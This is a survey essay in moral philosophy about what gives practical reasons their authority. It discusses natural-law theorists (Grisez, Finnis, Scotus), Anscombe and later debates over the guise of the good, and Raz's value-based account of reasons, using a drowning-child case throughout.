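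Grisez (1965), in *The First Principle of Practical Reason*, attacked a reading of Aquinas that he found among both defenders and critics. It holds, roughly, that God has written the command "Do good and avoid evil" in everyone's conscience, and that people learn what is evil by comparing actions with human nature. For example, they find that stealing does not fit human nature and deduce that they must not steal.

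Grisez thinks this is fundamentally wrong. Aquinas wrote that good is to be *pursued* as well as done, so "good" in the first principle covers ends such as health and knowledge as well as morally good actions. The principle resembles the principle of non-contradiction, which all consistent thought conforms to but which hardly ever appears as a premise in a proof. The other precepts, likewise, do not follow from the first principle as a premise. It requires that practical thinking aim at something good. The man who keeps walking to save his shoes meets this requirement, because dry shoes are good for something. The principle therefore guides bad deliberation as well as good, and further principles are needed to show what is wrong with his choice.

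Grisez also denies that people work out the basic goods from a theory of human nature. "Nature is not natural law", he writes. Human inclinations show reason what it could aim at. Someone can notice from the outside that people are curious and that learning satisfies them, but when he asks what to do, he sees knowledge as something to pursue, without needing proof. That knowledge is to be pursued is self-evident, though not true by definition. Grisez compares this to the proposition that rust is an oxide, which people come to see by understanding rust better, not by analysing the word.

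John Finnis, an Australian legal philosopher, developed this view in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). He lists seven basic goods, each of which makes action intelligible without reference to any further good:

- life, including health and safety
- knowledge for its own sake
- play
- aesthetic experience
- sociability, including friendship
- practical reasonableness, which is thinking well about how to live and acting on it
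- religion, in the broad sense of a concern with the ultimate order of things

Finnis holds that none of the seven basic goods is merely a means to another and that there is no objective ranking among them. This complicates the pond case. Dry shoes are only useful, but if the passer-by is in the middle of a football match, he is engaged in play, which is itself a basic good. Finnis cannot say that life outranks play, so he relies on requirements of practical reasonableness, one of which forbids arbitrary preferences among persons. A player who would expect others to stop the match if he were drowning has no good ground for refusing to stop it for the child.

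The best argument for Grisez and Finnis is that we cannot derive what we should do from a description of human nature alone. The fact that human beings tend to seek knowledge does not show that we should seek it, unless we add that what human beings tend to seek is worth having. But that is the sort of claim the derivation was supposed to establish. Grisez and Finnis can also cite the fact that children see the point of finding things out long before they have any theory of their own nature. Finnis adds that, for Aquinas, we come to know a thing's nature through its capacities, its capacities through its acts, and its acts through their objects. The objects of human acts are goods, so we would have to understand those goods before we could understand human nature.

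Critics such as Ralph McInerny and Henry Veatch reply that this leaves the list of goods without justification. Some people find revenge or domination as obviously worthwhile as knowledge. If Finnis can say only that they have failed to see what is self-evident, they can say the same of him. An account of human nature would explain why the list includes knowledge but not domination, because knowledge completes a rational animal and domination doesn't. Question 94 also gives the critics some support, since Aquinas says there that the order of the precepts follows the order of the natural inclinations.

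McInerny offers an example of reasoning from fact to obligation. Joe weighs two hundred and fifty pounds, and it is unhealthy to be overweight, so Joe ought to go on a diet. A follower of Grisez will ask what "unhealthy" means. If it means only that the extra weight interferes with Joe's heart and joints, Joe can accept this and still ask why he should diet. If it means that the weight is bad for him in a way he has reason to avoid, the argument already contains a practical premise. McInerny's best answer is that nobody can describe how a heart works without saying what it is for a heart to work well. But then the inference does not start from neutral facts. McInerny and Grisez's other critics have usefully shown that facts about living things are not neutral, but they have not derived values from neutral facts.

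Both sides may be right, because they are partly answering different questions. Grisez and Finnis mainly ask how people know the basic goods, while their critics ask what makes those things good. Finnis accepts that if human nature were different, human goods would be different. This is consistent with his view, because people can know the goods without knowing what explains them, just as they can know that water quenches thirst without knowing the chemistry that explains it. So if the question is what gives reasons their authority, the fact that nobody derives the goods from human nature does not show that the goods have no ground in it.

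Porter thinks that no truth about God or human nature could lead someone to conclude that good is worth pursuing, since he would already have to see that truth as bearing on something worth pursuing. She also denies that the first principle defines "good". To define it as "what is to be pursued", we would need an independent grasp of pursuit, but we recognise a movement as pursuit, and not as random motion, only by seeing it as directed towards some good, so we learn the two notions together. But she also holds that the principle expresses, in the form suited to a rational creature, the general truth that every creature seeks the full development of its kind.

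Porter compares Aquinas with two contemporary philosophers who disagree with each other. T. M. Scanlon treats truths about reasons as basic, while Christine Korsgaard derives norms from what it takes to be an agent. Porter finds Scanlon's point in Aquinas's claim that practical reasoning starts from principles that nothing else could justify. She finds Korsgaard's point in his claim that a creature's form both makes it what it is and sets the standard for its doing well. She suggests that Scanlon is describing the logic of normative claims, while Korsgaard is describing the metaphysics behind them.

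Porter notes that the agreement with Korsgaard has limits, because Aquinas thinks people can knowingly seek their fulfilment in something morally bad and still be agents. The agreement with Scanlon may be even more limited. Porter says Scanlon could accept the first principle as showing the logical form of reasons, since on that reading it explains nothing. But then he would have conceded nothing about the good. If the principle does explain why the drowning is a reason, by tracing it to what is good about rescue, then it is the kind of explanation Scanlon rejects. Porter says she is unsure whether he objects only to grounding reasons in non-normative facts or to grounding them in anything more general.

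### Norms that bind whatever one's aims

If reasons rest on what fulfils us, they can seem to bind us only because we want to be fulfilled. *Why Ought We Be Good?* develops this objection from the work of Dietrich von Hildebrand, a twentieth-century German Catholic philosopher. Hildebrand distinguished three ways things matter to us. An undeserved compliment is merely satisfying. Water is objectively good for a thirsty person, but he stops being motivated by it once he has drunk enough. Other things, such as loving one's neighbour, are important in themselves and call for a response whatever we want or need.

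On this basis, the paper defines a categorical norm as one whose requirements no purely descriptive concept captures, and which binds people independently of all their prior aims, including their inborn desire for their own perfection. The charge is that Aquinas has no room for such norms. "If you want to go to London, take this train" does not explain why you ought to go to London. Even if everyone necessarily wanted to go there, the instruction would still depend on that desire. The paper compares this to a man forced at gunpoint to play baseball. Being unable to leave the game does not give its rules any authority over him.

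The paper also gives a regress argument against readers like McInerny. Suppose that Joe ought to diet because dieting is conducive to health. Then it is correct to explain his obligation that way. But "correct" is also a normative word, so its application needs a descriptive explanation, which must itself be correct, and so on without end. This regress is less damaging than it looks, because if the facts about Joe's health explain why he ought to diet, they do so at the first step. It is also true that this explanation is correct, but that further truth depends on the first and doesn't have to come before it.

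The more general argument applies to Grisez and Finnis as well. People cannot be obligated to will what they cannot help willing. Aquinas holds that they cannot help willing the good in general and that all their choices proceed from this. The paper concludes that they have no categorical obligations, not even an obligation to believe a sound argument for Aquinas's theory.

A Thomist can accept the first premise and reject the conclusion. Nobody has an obligation to want the good in general, but the choice at the pond is between saving the child and walking on, and for Aquinas the will is free with regard to particular goods like these. The paper allows that having desires might be a condition of having obligations. So the Thomist can treat the will's tendency towards the good as an enabling condition, without which you could not respond to any reason, while holding that the value of the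 child's life grounds the reason to save her. On this reading, the norm does not depend on your wanting to be happy, and it binds even someone who would rather not be fulfilled.

The reply works only if the child's life has value that bears on you, which brings back the problem about each thing's desire for its own perfection. Elsewhere in the *Summa*, Aquinas says that a part naturally loves the good of the whole more than its own, as when a hand goes up to shield the body from a blow or a good citizen risks death for the city. He also counts love of God and love of neighbour as the two most basic precepts of natural law. If human beings are by nature parts of a community, caring about its other members is part of their fulfilment and not just a means to it. A critic will say that this gets the explanation backwards, because caring for the child may well complete you as a human being, but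 it seems to do so because she is worth caring for.

### Scotus on justice and advantage

John Duns Scotus (c. 1266–1308), a Franciscan of the generation after Aquinas, built a rival account on this idea. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him as the ablest of the voluntarists, who gave the will primacy over the intellect. Henry of Ghent, another voluntarist, compared the will to a lord who decides where to go and the intellect to a servant who carries the lamp.

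Scotus took from Anselm of Canterbury the idea that the will has two basic inclinations. The affection for advantage draws people towards their own happiness and perfection. The affection for justice draws them to love things as their worth deserves, whether or not they benefit. Following Anselm, Scotus imagines an angel with only the affection for advantage. It could not sin, because it could not avoid seeking its own happiness as strongly as it could. The affection for justice makes the will free because it allows a person to refrain from seeking his own good in ways he should not.

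Aquinas would say that seeking one's own perfection and loving what deserves love never finally conflict, since such love is part of a person's perfection. Scotus can accept that they go together, but he holds that they are different motives, and that a person who loved God only as the source of his own happiness would not be loving God as he ought. God would deserve love even if, impossibly, loving him did us no good. In the same way, the child's worth would call for a response even from someone whose life the response would not improve.

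Scotus therefore separates justice from fulfilment but not from goodness, since the reason to love God is still that God is good. This suggests that the objection from categorical norms counts against grounding reasons in the *agent's* good, but not against grounding them in what is good. Scotus's own theory is less helpful about the pond. He thought that only the commandments about God belong to natural law in the strict sense. The commandments about other people are in harmony with it but do not follow from it necessarily, and God could make exceptions to them. So although Scotus explains how someone could act for the sake of another's worth, he makes part of what we owe one another depend on God's will.

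## Anscombe and the claim that we act for what we see as good

Aquinas held that people can will only what they apprehend as good in some respect. Elizabeth Anscombe, an English Catholic philosopher and pupil of Ludwig Wittgenstein, helped to bring this claim, known as the guise of the good, back into philosophy with *Intention* (1957). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, she wrote the book after opposing defenders of President Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Japan. She thought that they had failed to understand what he had done, because a man who moves his hand to sign a paper may also be intentionally causing people's deaths.

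The book is mainly about what makes an action intentional, and Anscombe brings in the good when she explains what it is to want something. The survey article *The Guise of the Good* notes that readers disagree about whether she accepted the guise of the good in its general form. But both defenders and critics still argue about her examples.

### The question "Why?"

Anscombe defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies in the sense in which an answer gives a reason for acting. This definition would be circular if we could explain "reason for acting" only in terms of intentional action, so she identifies the relevant sense by looking at the answers people give.

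A person can answer the question by rejecting it. Suppose you are wading into the pond and someone asks why you are splashing the dog on the bank. If you say you didn't know you were, you are not splashing the dog intentionally, although you are wading intentionally and the same leg movements do both. A person also rejects the question if he noticed what he was doing only by watching himself, or if he can cite only a cause, as when something startles him and he knocks a cup off the table.

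In other answers, you accept the question. You might mention something in the future ("to get the child out"), interpret what you are doing ("out of friendship"), or mention something in the past, as a man does when he says he killed someone for killing his brother. Being startled also has a cause in the past, but the avenger thinks of the past event as a harm and of his own action as a harm in return. Anscombe therefore uses the notions of good and harm well before she discusses desire.

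Anscombe also allows the answer "for no particular reason", which someone might give about doodling. Someone who gives this answer accepts the question "Why?", just as someone who answers "none" accepts the question of how much money is in their pocket. But the answer does not always make sense. If a man collected all the green books in his house, spread them out on the roof and said he was doing it for no particular reason, we would not understand him. And if people never gave any other answer, there would be no such thing as intentional action.

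Anscombe's main example is a man pumping poisoned water into the supply of a house. If we keep asking him why, he answers that he is moving his arm up and down to work the pump, working the pump to fill the tank, and filling the tank to poison the people who live there. Each answer gives a wider description of what he is doing and states the intention with which he does what the previous answer described. He may also be casting a funny shadow on the rock behind him, but that description is not part of the series. If he knew about the poison but said that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job, his answer would not be the kind that makes the poisoning intentional. But Anscombe then asks whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by what he says.

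### Where the answers stop

Anscombe criticises the Aristotelian argument that all of a person's actions must have one final end. But she thinks that when someone wants something, we can keep asking what he wants it for until he gives a desirability characterisation, a description of what is desirable about it. After that, there is no point in asking "What for?" again. If you say you are wading in to reach a child, and want to reach her to save her life, anyone who then asks what you want to save her life *for* has probably misunderstood you.

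Anscombe shows what happens when such a description is missing by imagining a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. Someone asks what for, and he replies that he doesn't want it for anything. The questioner will then try to find out what is desirable about it. Perhaps the mud is a symbol, or the man enjoys its smell. If he rejects every such suggestion and says that philosophers have taught us that anything can be an object of desire, and he just happens to want this, Anscombe thinks he is talking nonsense.

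Anscombe's point allows that someone could want a saucer of mud. A man who wanted it because it smelled of the river he grew up beside would be easy to understand. Tenenbaum (2013), in *Guise of the Good*, raises the different difficulty that a saucer of mud is neither an action nor a state of affairs, and so may not be the right kind of thing to desire. On this view, "I want a saucer of mud" sounds odd for the same reason as "I believe a saucer of mud". We can repair the example by supposing that the man wants to *hold* a saucer of mud. But then, as Tenenbaum says, an opponent could still reply that this desire is unusual but perfectly coherent.

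A desirability characterisation can be wicked. In another of Anscombe's examples, a Nazi says that it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour exterminating Jews. This tells us what he sees in doing it, so it makes no sense to keep asking what he wants to do it for. His reasoning may contain no fallacy, but we can still attack it for starting from an appalling idea of what is fitting.

Anscombe thinks we can make sense even of the more difficult case of Satan, who says "Evil, be thou my good" in John Milton's *Paradise Lost* and so seems to choose evil for being evil. We can ask him what is good about its being evil. He might answer that goodness is slavish and inglorious, and that choosing evil preserves, in Anscombe's words, "intact liberty in the unsubmissiveness of my will". A person could want such freedom from a master. Calvin Seminary's notes on *Wickedness*, a 1984 book by the philosopher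 Mary Midgley, record a question Satan could still face, whether his dignity really matters more than his entire happiness and that of his followers. He could admit that it doesn't and still think his freedom is worth something.

Anscombe sums this up with the Latin tag *bonum est multiplex*, meaning that good takes many forms. A person must see something good in what he wants, but no particular good compels him to want it, and he need not think it morally good or best overall. Bond (1981), in *On Desiring the Desirable*, notes that for Anscombe the good the person has in mind must also "really be one of the many forms of good". Someone who drinks a quack remedy for his health meets this condition because health really is a good, even though he is wrong about the remedy. This condition is stronger than the claim that people must *think* they see something good, and much harder to defend,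 since people seem to disagree about what is worth having and not only about how to get it.

### The man who turns on radios

The American philosopher Warren Quinn used a similar example in *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993) to argue against the view that desires give us reasons. He imagines being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He does not do it to hear music, the news or anything else, and he sees nothing good in it.

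Many philosophers think a desire is such a disposition, a state that tends to make a person bring something about. If they are right, the man desires to turn on radios. And if desires give reasons just by being desires, he has a reason to turn on every silent radio he passes. Quinn thinks he has no reason at all to do so.

A defender of desire could reply that the man has a very weak reason, which we overlook because almost anything would outweigh it. But suppose he is bored in a waiting room, with a radio within reach, and has no reason not to turn it on. Even a very weak reason should now make turning it on sensible, but there still seems to be no point in it. Another defence is that a real desire involves more than a disposition, because it also involves something like enjoying the thing or looking forward to it. This is plausible, but if the man enjoys turning on radios, there is something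 good about doing it, and a supporter of the good will say that the enjoyment gives him the reason. The example therefore counts strongly against grounding reasons in bare dispositions. It counts less against theories that appeal to what someone would want after careful reflection, because the man might well then want to be rid of the habit.

The example also poses a problem for the guise of the good, which is false if the man turns on radios intentionally and sees nothing good in doing so. Its defenders have to say that he has a compulsion, or that his disposition is not really a desire. Anscombe could compare him with the man who puts green books on the roof, whose answer to "Why?" we cannot understand.

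Quinn concluded that a desire can make an action rational only because it involves seeing something as good. But if the man came to believe that silent radios are in pain, he would see something good in turning them on but would still have no normative reason to do it.

### From seeing a reason to seeing something good

The guise of the good is a claim about motives, so it does not show that reasons get their authority from the good. Everyone might see something good in what they do and still be mistaken about what makes their reasons count, just as nearly everyone once believed that the sun moved round the earth.

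Kiesewetter's *Egalitarian Justice as a Challenge for the Value-Based Theory of Practical Reasons* (2023) sets out the materials for the best argument across this gap. It begins with what is involved in acting for a reason:

1. Someone who acts intentionally acts for a reason.
2. Someone who acts for a reason takes himself to have a reason, so he takes something to count in favour of the action.
3. Someone who takes something to count in favour of an action takes the action to be good in some way.
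4. So someone who acts intentionally takes the action to be good in some way.

The conclusion is a version of the guise of the good. The first step needs an exception for doodling and other things that people do for no particular reason. The value-based theory supports the third step. If facts are reasons because they show what is good about an action, we should expect people who take themselves to have a reason to also take the action to be good. A supporter can also argue for the theory on the grounds that it explains why we find it hard to understand people who claim to have a reason but see nothing good in acting on it.

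Anscombe observes that "I want" does not belong among the premises of a practical syllogism, although the first premise has to mention something the person wants. Someone who wades into a pond to save a child reasons from the child's danger and the good of saving her, not from his own desire to save her. If his desire were what made the danger a reason, it would be odd for it to be missing from his thinking. This argument to the best explanation has some force against the view that desires ground reasons.

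But there are other ways to explain the same facts. Thomas Hobbes held that when a man calls something good, he means only that he desires it. On this view, people see whatever they want as good, but only because they want it. Alex Gregory, a contemporary philosopher, proposes replacing the guise of the good with a "guise of reasons", on which people act on what they see as reasons and talk of the good adds nothing. Anyone who thinks that reasons are more basic than value will find this attractive.

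If we accept the guise of the good, it gives us some evidence for the value-based theory, but it cannot settle whether the theory is true. People can take something to be a reason without any view about what makes it one, so the theory could be true even if the third step is false. The third step could also be true without the theory, since Kiesewetter thinks there may always be something good about doing what we have reason to do, even where, as with promises, the goodness depends on the reason.

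### Desiring the bad

The argument also depends on the guise of the good, which many philosophers think is false. Michael Stocker argued in *Desiring the Bad* (1979) that what people want often differs from what they think good. According to Willows's *Good, Actually* (2022), Stocker describes people who have become jaded or bitter and who may still think their old goals are good but no longer care about them. Depression can have the same effect.

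These cases show that people don't always want what they see as good, but the guise of the good is only the converse claim, that people see something good in whatever they want. A depressed woman who sees the value of meeting her friends but stays in bed is a counterexample only if she sees nothing good in staying in bed.

Cases in which people want something bad are a greater threat to this claim. Stocker points out that people sometimes want to harm themselves or others, and he doubts that they are always after some hidden good. Tenenbaum discusses two further examples. Gary Watson's squash player loses a match and feels an urge to smash his opponent with his racket, though he sees no value in doing so. Augustine recalls stealing pears as a boy and says that he had no motive for his wickedness "except wickedness itself". Augustine's case may be less clear than it looks, because he goes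 on to wonder whether he was enjoying a false kind of freedom by doing with impunity what was forbidden, which is close to what Anscombe says about Satan. The squash player is harder to explain this way, and it seems dogmatic to insist that he must secretly believe that hitting his opponent would be good.

Tenenbaum agrees that it is implausible that people want only what they believe on reflection to be good. He argues that to desire something is for it to *appear* good, which is different from believing that it is good. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after you have measured them. Similarly, hitting his opponent may look good to the squash player even though he knows that it isn't.

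To explain weakness of will, Tenenbaum takes a further distinction from Donald Davidson. Suppose a passer-by judges that, all things considered, he should wade in to save the child, but he walks on to keep his shoes dry. Davidson distinguishes that judgement from an unqualified or "all-out" judgement about what is better. The passer-by's all-out judgement is in favour of walking on. He is irrational because this conflicts with his all-things-considered judgement, but he can still act this way. On Tenenbaum's view, desires are appearances of the good, and intentions are all-out judgements about it.

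The comparison with the Müller-Lyer illusion shows that the squash player does not refute the guise of the good, but not that his urge is an appearance of the good. We can check how the lines look to someone by asking. But if the squash player says that hitting his opponent does not even look good to him, the only evidence that it does may be that he wants to do it. Tenenbaum himself thinks that arguing from examples is likely to end in stalemate, and that both sides need more general arguments.

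### Does desire aim at the good?

David Velleman's general argument in *The Guise of the Good* (1992) starts from a difference between belief and desire. If a belief does not match the world, the belief is mistaken. But a desire represents something as to be brought about, so if the world does not match it, the thing to change is the world. Velleman accepts that someone who wants a thing treats it as if it were good, but he denies that this requires judging it to be good, just as treating a man like dirt does not require judging him to be dirt. Willows makes the same point with a woman whose dinner has given her a cramp, who may behave as though she had judged the meal to be bad when perhaps she only has a cramp. Small children and animals also want things, although they may have no idea of goodness.

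Velleman complained that Anscombe's Satan is still at heart a lover of the good. He would see no need to make Satan want freedom or anything else Satan thinks good. Fremstedal (2023) notes that Velleman and others treat despair as almost a paradigm of diabolic evil. They think a person in despair may want things because they are bad, with no further thought of what is good about them.

Tenenbaum answers the point about children by distinguishing what a desire represents from what it aims at. A small child can believe there is a cat under the bed without having the concept of truth. Her belief still aims at truth, and she is mistaken if there is no cat. In the same way, a desire can aim at the good without having the word "good" in its content. Tenenbaum calls the good the "formal end" of desire, as truth is the formal end of belief.

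Velleman later argued that any claim of this kind is either false or trivial. If "good" means something definite, such as pleasure or knowledge, then not every intentional action aims at it. If it just means whatever people aim at, the claim is true but tells us nothing. Philip Clark replied that there is a middle position. He thinks anyone who reasons about what to do must aim at a general idea of a good life, which people can share while disagreeing about what such a life contains. Tenenbaum similarly thinks that the idea of the good restricts what can count as practical reasoning, even without a theory of which things are good.

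Clark also argues against Velleman's own proposal that action aims at conscious control of what one does. A man who acts on a foolish reason may be in perfect control of what he is doing, so if control were the aim, it would be unclear what he had done wrong. If action aims at the good, his mistake resembles believing something on poor evidence. Being able to explain the mistake is an advantage of Clark's view, but it does not show that only the good could provide such a standard. Gregory could say that the man's mistake is to treat something as a reason when it isn't one.

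Kieran Setiya, in *Sympathy for the Devil* (2010), objects to the inference that someone who acts for a reason must take himself to have a reason. He accepts Anscombe's point that someone who acts intentionally can answer the question "Why?". But suppose a man refuses to hire a woman because she is foreign. We can truly say that her being foreign is why he refuses and that it does not count in favour of refusing at all. Setiya asks why the man could not believe both things himself. If he could, he would be acting for a reason while seeing nothing good in what he does.

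Tenenbaum replies that two claims can be consistent even though nobody could sensibly believe both about himself. In Moore's paradox, for example, "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining" may well be true of me, but it would be absurd for me to believe it. This shows that Setiya's inference is not valid as it stands, but not that the man's two beliefs would be absurd in the same way. The sentence about the rain is absurd because believing that it is raining already commits me to its being true. For the man's case to be similar, acting on a consideration would have to commit him to thinking that it favours the action, which Setiya denies. Smokers do say things like "I'm having one because I'm bored, and that's no reason to smoke." They may mean only that boredom isn't a good *enough* reason, but showing that they can never mean more than that would take further argument.

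Setiya also thinks that defenders seriously weaken their position if they insist that even unreflective xenophobia aims at the good, because a kind of reasoning that does so and still leads to something so obviously bad can no longer be part of a moral ideal. This matters for the authority of reasons because the more easily an action counts as aiming at the good, the less we can infer from that aim about whether there is anything to be said for the action.

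Setiya denies that acting for what we see as good is part of rational agency as such. His argument leaves open that human beings tend to act this way, and he says this may be a fact about human nature of the kind Thompson calls natural-historical, like the fact that wolves hunt in packs. Raz and some other defenders of the guise of the good have likewise retreated to the claim that people act under it in normal cases. That claim is compatible with the example of Satan, but it gives less support to any conclusion about what reasons are.

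### The metaphysical reading

Some philosophers think this dispute leaves out the foundations on which Aristotle and Aquinas built. Oderberg (2015), in *All for the Good*, starts, like Aquinas, from the view that badness is a lack, and argues that nobody can aim at a lack alone. Suppose Fergus wants to get to Scotland and can take only the high road or the low road. If his *only* aim were to avoid the high road, staggering about in a field would achieve it just as well. A sane Fergus takes the low road because he sees something worthwhile in going that way. Similarly, a skilled builder who deliberately builds a wall at an angle, despite instructions to build it straight, must be after something else, such as the thrill of disobeying or finishing early.

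Oderberg concludes that an immoral person always aims at something really good, though not the good to pursue in the circumstances. Like Anscombe, he reads Milton's Satan as looking to evil for something good, such as power or the satisfaction of his own will. He says that a sadist aims at the pleasure of inflicting pain, and that pleasure is a good. Holmen (2015) describes a similar claim, that being cruel merely for the sake of cruelty is as impossible as a square circle.

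The sadist is a difficult case for this view. He seems to enjoy his victim's pain because he already wanted the victim to suffer. Joseph Butler argued similarly in the eighteenth century that we could not get pleasure from most things unless we first wanted them for something other than the pleasure. If so, pleasure cannot explain why the sadist wanted the suffering. Oderberg says that the sadist intends the evil only indirectly, as a by-product of what he really wants. That might be true of someone who tolerates another's pain for the sake of a thrill, but it misdescribes someone who would feel cheated if the victim were only pretending.

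Willows distinguishes the psychological claim, that people see something good in what they do, from an older metaphysical one. Aristotle and Aquinas hold that every change realises some potential, as when a bean becomes a beanstalk. Because they equate actuality with goodness, they also hold that every change tends towards something good, in plants and bodily organs as well as in people. Willows thinks that modern defenders have tried to rest the whole thesis on the nature of rational agency, which was never meant to support all of it.

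Willows argues that Velleman's examples do not threaten the older view, because on that view desire aims at the good whether or not anyone makes a judgement about it. But this reply changes the question from how agents see their actions to what their actions tend towards. Willows recognises the difficulty and tries to connect the two through appetite, the power that gives an animal's movement its target. If every movement tends towards some good, the argument goes, appetite must do so too. This may show that what the squash player wants would realise some potential, as landing a blow certainly would, but it does not show that he sees the blow as good or that realising a potential gives him any reason to strike.

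If Aquinas is right about goodness, however, the guise of the good and the authority of reasons have a common source, because the goodness of the child's life both attracts the will of someone who recognises it and makes it worth wading in to save her. We would then need no separate argument from psychology. But few contemporary philosophers accept his identification of goodness with being, and it still doesn't explain why the child's good should matter to a stranger.

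## Raz on reasons as facts that make actions good

Joseph Raz (1939–2022), a legal and moral philosopher who taught at Oxford and Columbia, also tied reasons to the good but, unlike Aquinas, did not equate goodness with being. He developed his account in *Engaging Reason* (1999), *From Normativity to Responsibility* (2011) and the collection *The Roots of Normativity* (2022), edited by Ulrike Heuer.

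In *Engaging Reason*, Raz argues that a reason for an action is a fact that makes the action "good in some respect and to some degree". If a child is drowning in a pond, the fact that wading in will save her makes wading in good, and so is a reason to do it. An action can be good in one respect and terrible overall, so the fact that walking on would keep your shoes dry is a reason to walk on, though it comes nowhere near justifying it.

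### Reasons and Reason

Raz uses "Reason", with a capital letter, for our general capacity to recognise and respond to reasons. In *Reason, Reasons & Normativity*, he asks what this capacity has to do with reasons, since hunger is a reason to eat, but animals that cannot reason also eat when they are hungry. He answers that hunger and the instinct to avoid fire each deal with a different sort of reason, whereas Reason can in principle deal with any reason that applies to us. But Reason does not create reasons. Because it can malfunction, there must be a standard by which it succeeds or fails, so reasons cannot simply be whatever it picks out.

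Raz counts a mental power as part of Reason if someone can be irrational in using it, and not only because something else about the person is irrational. Forgetting an appointment is not irrational, so memory is only an aid to Reason. Deciding to do what you think is worse is irrational even if you made no mistake in working out what was better, so the power to decide is part of Reason. Raz tentatively includes the capacity for emotion, because someone can rationally believe that a danger is slight and still feel terror out of proportion to it.

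### The normative-explanatory nexus

Raz thinks that every normative reason must be able to explain the action it favours, a claim he calls the normative-explanatory nexus. In *Reasons*, a chapter of *From Normativity to Responsibility*, he starts from Bernard Williams's remark that if there are reasons for action, people must sometimes act for them. Raz adds that a reason must explain the action *because* it is a reason. If he promised someone a copy of his book, the promise can explain why he hands it over, since he recognises it as a reason to do so. Low air pressure in the mountains might also affect what he does, but it would do so whether or not he noticed it.

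In the pond case, the explanation Raz has in mind has four steps. You believe that the child is drowning and see that this calls for help. You believe it because she really is drowning, and you formed the belief rationally. Her drowning therefore helps explain why you wade in. Finally, your awareness of her danger guides you as you go, so that if she drifts to the left, you turn left. If the sight of her had instead made you so dizzy that you fell into the water, her drowning would explain why you were in the pond, but not in the way the nexus requires.

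Suppose a passer-by plunges into the water after a floating doll because he believes a child is drowning. A critic might say that his belief explains his plunge even though there is no child, so when a child really is drowning, the rescuer's belief alone seems enough to explain what he does. Raz agrees that the belief explains the action, but thinks an explanation that also mentions the child is better, because it shows that the rescuer succeeded in doing what he set out to do. The man who went after the doll was also trying to act for a good reason, but he failed because that reason did not exist.

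If Raz is right about the nexus, the value of an action is not enough to give someone a reason to do it. Suppose that Nate's friends are hiding in his living room for a surprise party. The fact that they are there makes going in good, but that fact cannot guide him without spoiling the surprise, so on Raz's view it is not a reason for him to go in.

Many philosophers find this hard to accept, because one of the friends could truly whisper to another that Nate has an excellent reason to go into the living room. Raz could reply that Nate may have other reasons. If a friend tells Nate that he will be glad he went in, Nate can act on that without knowing why it is true. But this reply works only if someone tells Nate something, and it seems odd that he would have no reason to go in until his friend speaks.

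Chang (2013), in *Raz on Reasons, Reason, and Rationality*, argues that Raz's interpretation of the nexus excludes too much. Raz says that only facts we could in principle come to know can be reasons. Chang replies that a coming earthquake in southern California can be a reason to stay away even if you cannot know about it and have only a hunch. Her more serious objection is that Raz applies the nexus to individual agents, so a fact is a reason for a particular person only if it could explain what that person does. Chang points out that Hitler may have been unable to see the humanity of Jews as a reason not to murder them, yet it was certainly a reason for him not to.

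The same problem arises at the pond if the passer-by is so callous that he could never see a child's drowning as a reason to do anything. Thompson accepted that a Martian might have no reason to save the child, but here we would have to say the same of a human being. Chang would avoid this by asking what a human being without defects could recognise. Raz can also loosen his requirement, since he allows that a person may be in a position to know something without knowing it. But the more loosely he understands what someone "can" recognise, the less the nexus helps to separate reasons from other facts that make actions good.

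### Acting for what seems to be a reason

The nexus concerns reasons that really exist. Raz also holds a weakened version of the guise of the good, which concerns how agents see their own actions. On this view, anyone who acts with an intention or purpose acts for what appears to be a reason. If reasons are facts that make actions good, such a person takes the action to be good in some way.

Raz's version is weaker than the traditional one because he does not apply it to everything people do intentionally. A man who scratches his head or doodles acts intentionally but with no purpose in mind. A driver brakes, steers and changes gear intentionally, often without noticing, and the reason he sees is for the journey as a whole. Raz's version therefore allows for the actions that Anscombe said people do for no particular reason. It is also compatible with weakness of will, because someone who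 walks past the pond to keep his shoes dry can know that he is acting for a genuine but lesser reason.

Raz's restriction of the guise of the good to actions done with a purpose avoids some counterexamples, but not the hardest ones. It does not help with Setiya's example of the man who refuses to hire a woman because she is foreign, since he acts with a purpose. Raz has to say that the man must see something in favour of refusing, or find some other reason that the man thinks he has.

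### When reasons leave the choice open

Raz thinks the main role of reasons is to make some responses eligible, meaning appropriate to choose. Usually several options are eligible, and the reasons do not favour one over the rest. Bridges (2023) notes in *Beyond 'Rationalism'* that Raz thought this important enough to call it "the basic belief".

Raz calls two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. Suppose a young woman has to choose between a place in an orchestra as a cellist and a place on a course in children's nursing. Playing music well and looking after sick children are both worth doing, so she has reasons to take up each career. She thinks hard about her talents, the hours and the pay, and cannot say that either career would be better. If they were equally good, any improvement in one would make it the better choice. But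 if the orchestra offers her another £500 a year, the job is slightly better than it was and still no better than nursing, so the two careers were not equally good.

Her reasons still rule out many options. If a second hospital offers the same course with worse teaching, a longer journey and no compensating advantage, she should choose the first. But her reasons don't settle whether she should be a nurse or a cellist, and neither choice would be a mistake.

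Raz imagines a "rationalist" who thinks a woman's choice to be a cellist would be unintelligible if she saw no stronger reason to be a cellist than to be a nurse. Her reasons could not explain why she chose the cello, and the choice would seem to be something that happened to her. Raz replies that her reasons explain part of what she did, because they show what was worth choosing in a life of music, and that her will explains the rest. She may just want to be a cellist, that is, have an attachment that her reasons allow but do not require.

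Bridges agrees that reasons usually leave several options open, but thinks Raz concedes too much to the rationalist by assuming that a complete explanation must always say why the person did not do something else. If you ask a friend why she drove downtown and she says she went for a haircut, she has answered your question. You could then ask why she didn't take the train, and she might have an answer, but her first explanation didn't depend on it. In the same way, "I wanted a life in music" can explain the cellist's choice even if there is nothing to say about why she preferred it to nursing. This seems right, and it suits Raz's view of reasons better than his own reply does, since the explanation no longer needs a further force to complete it.

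Chang objects instead that Raz makes rational agents too passive, because the world determines both what their reasons are and how they should respond. The career example seems to answer this, since the world does not determine which job the young woman should take. But Chang wants the will to help determine what our reasons are, and for Raz it only selects among options that our reasons already make eligible.

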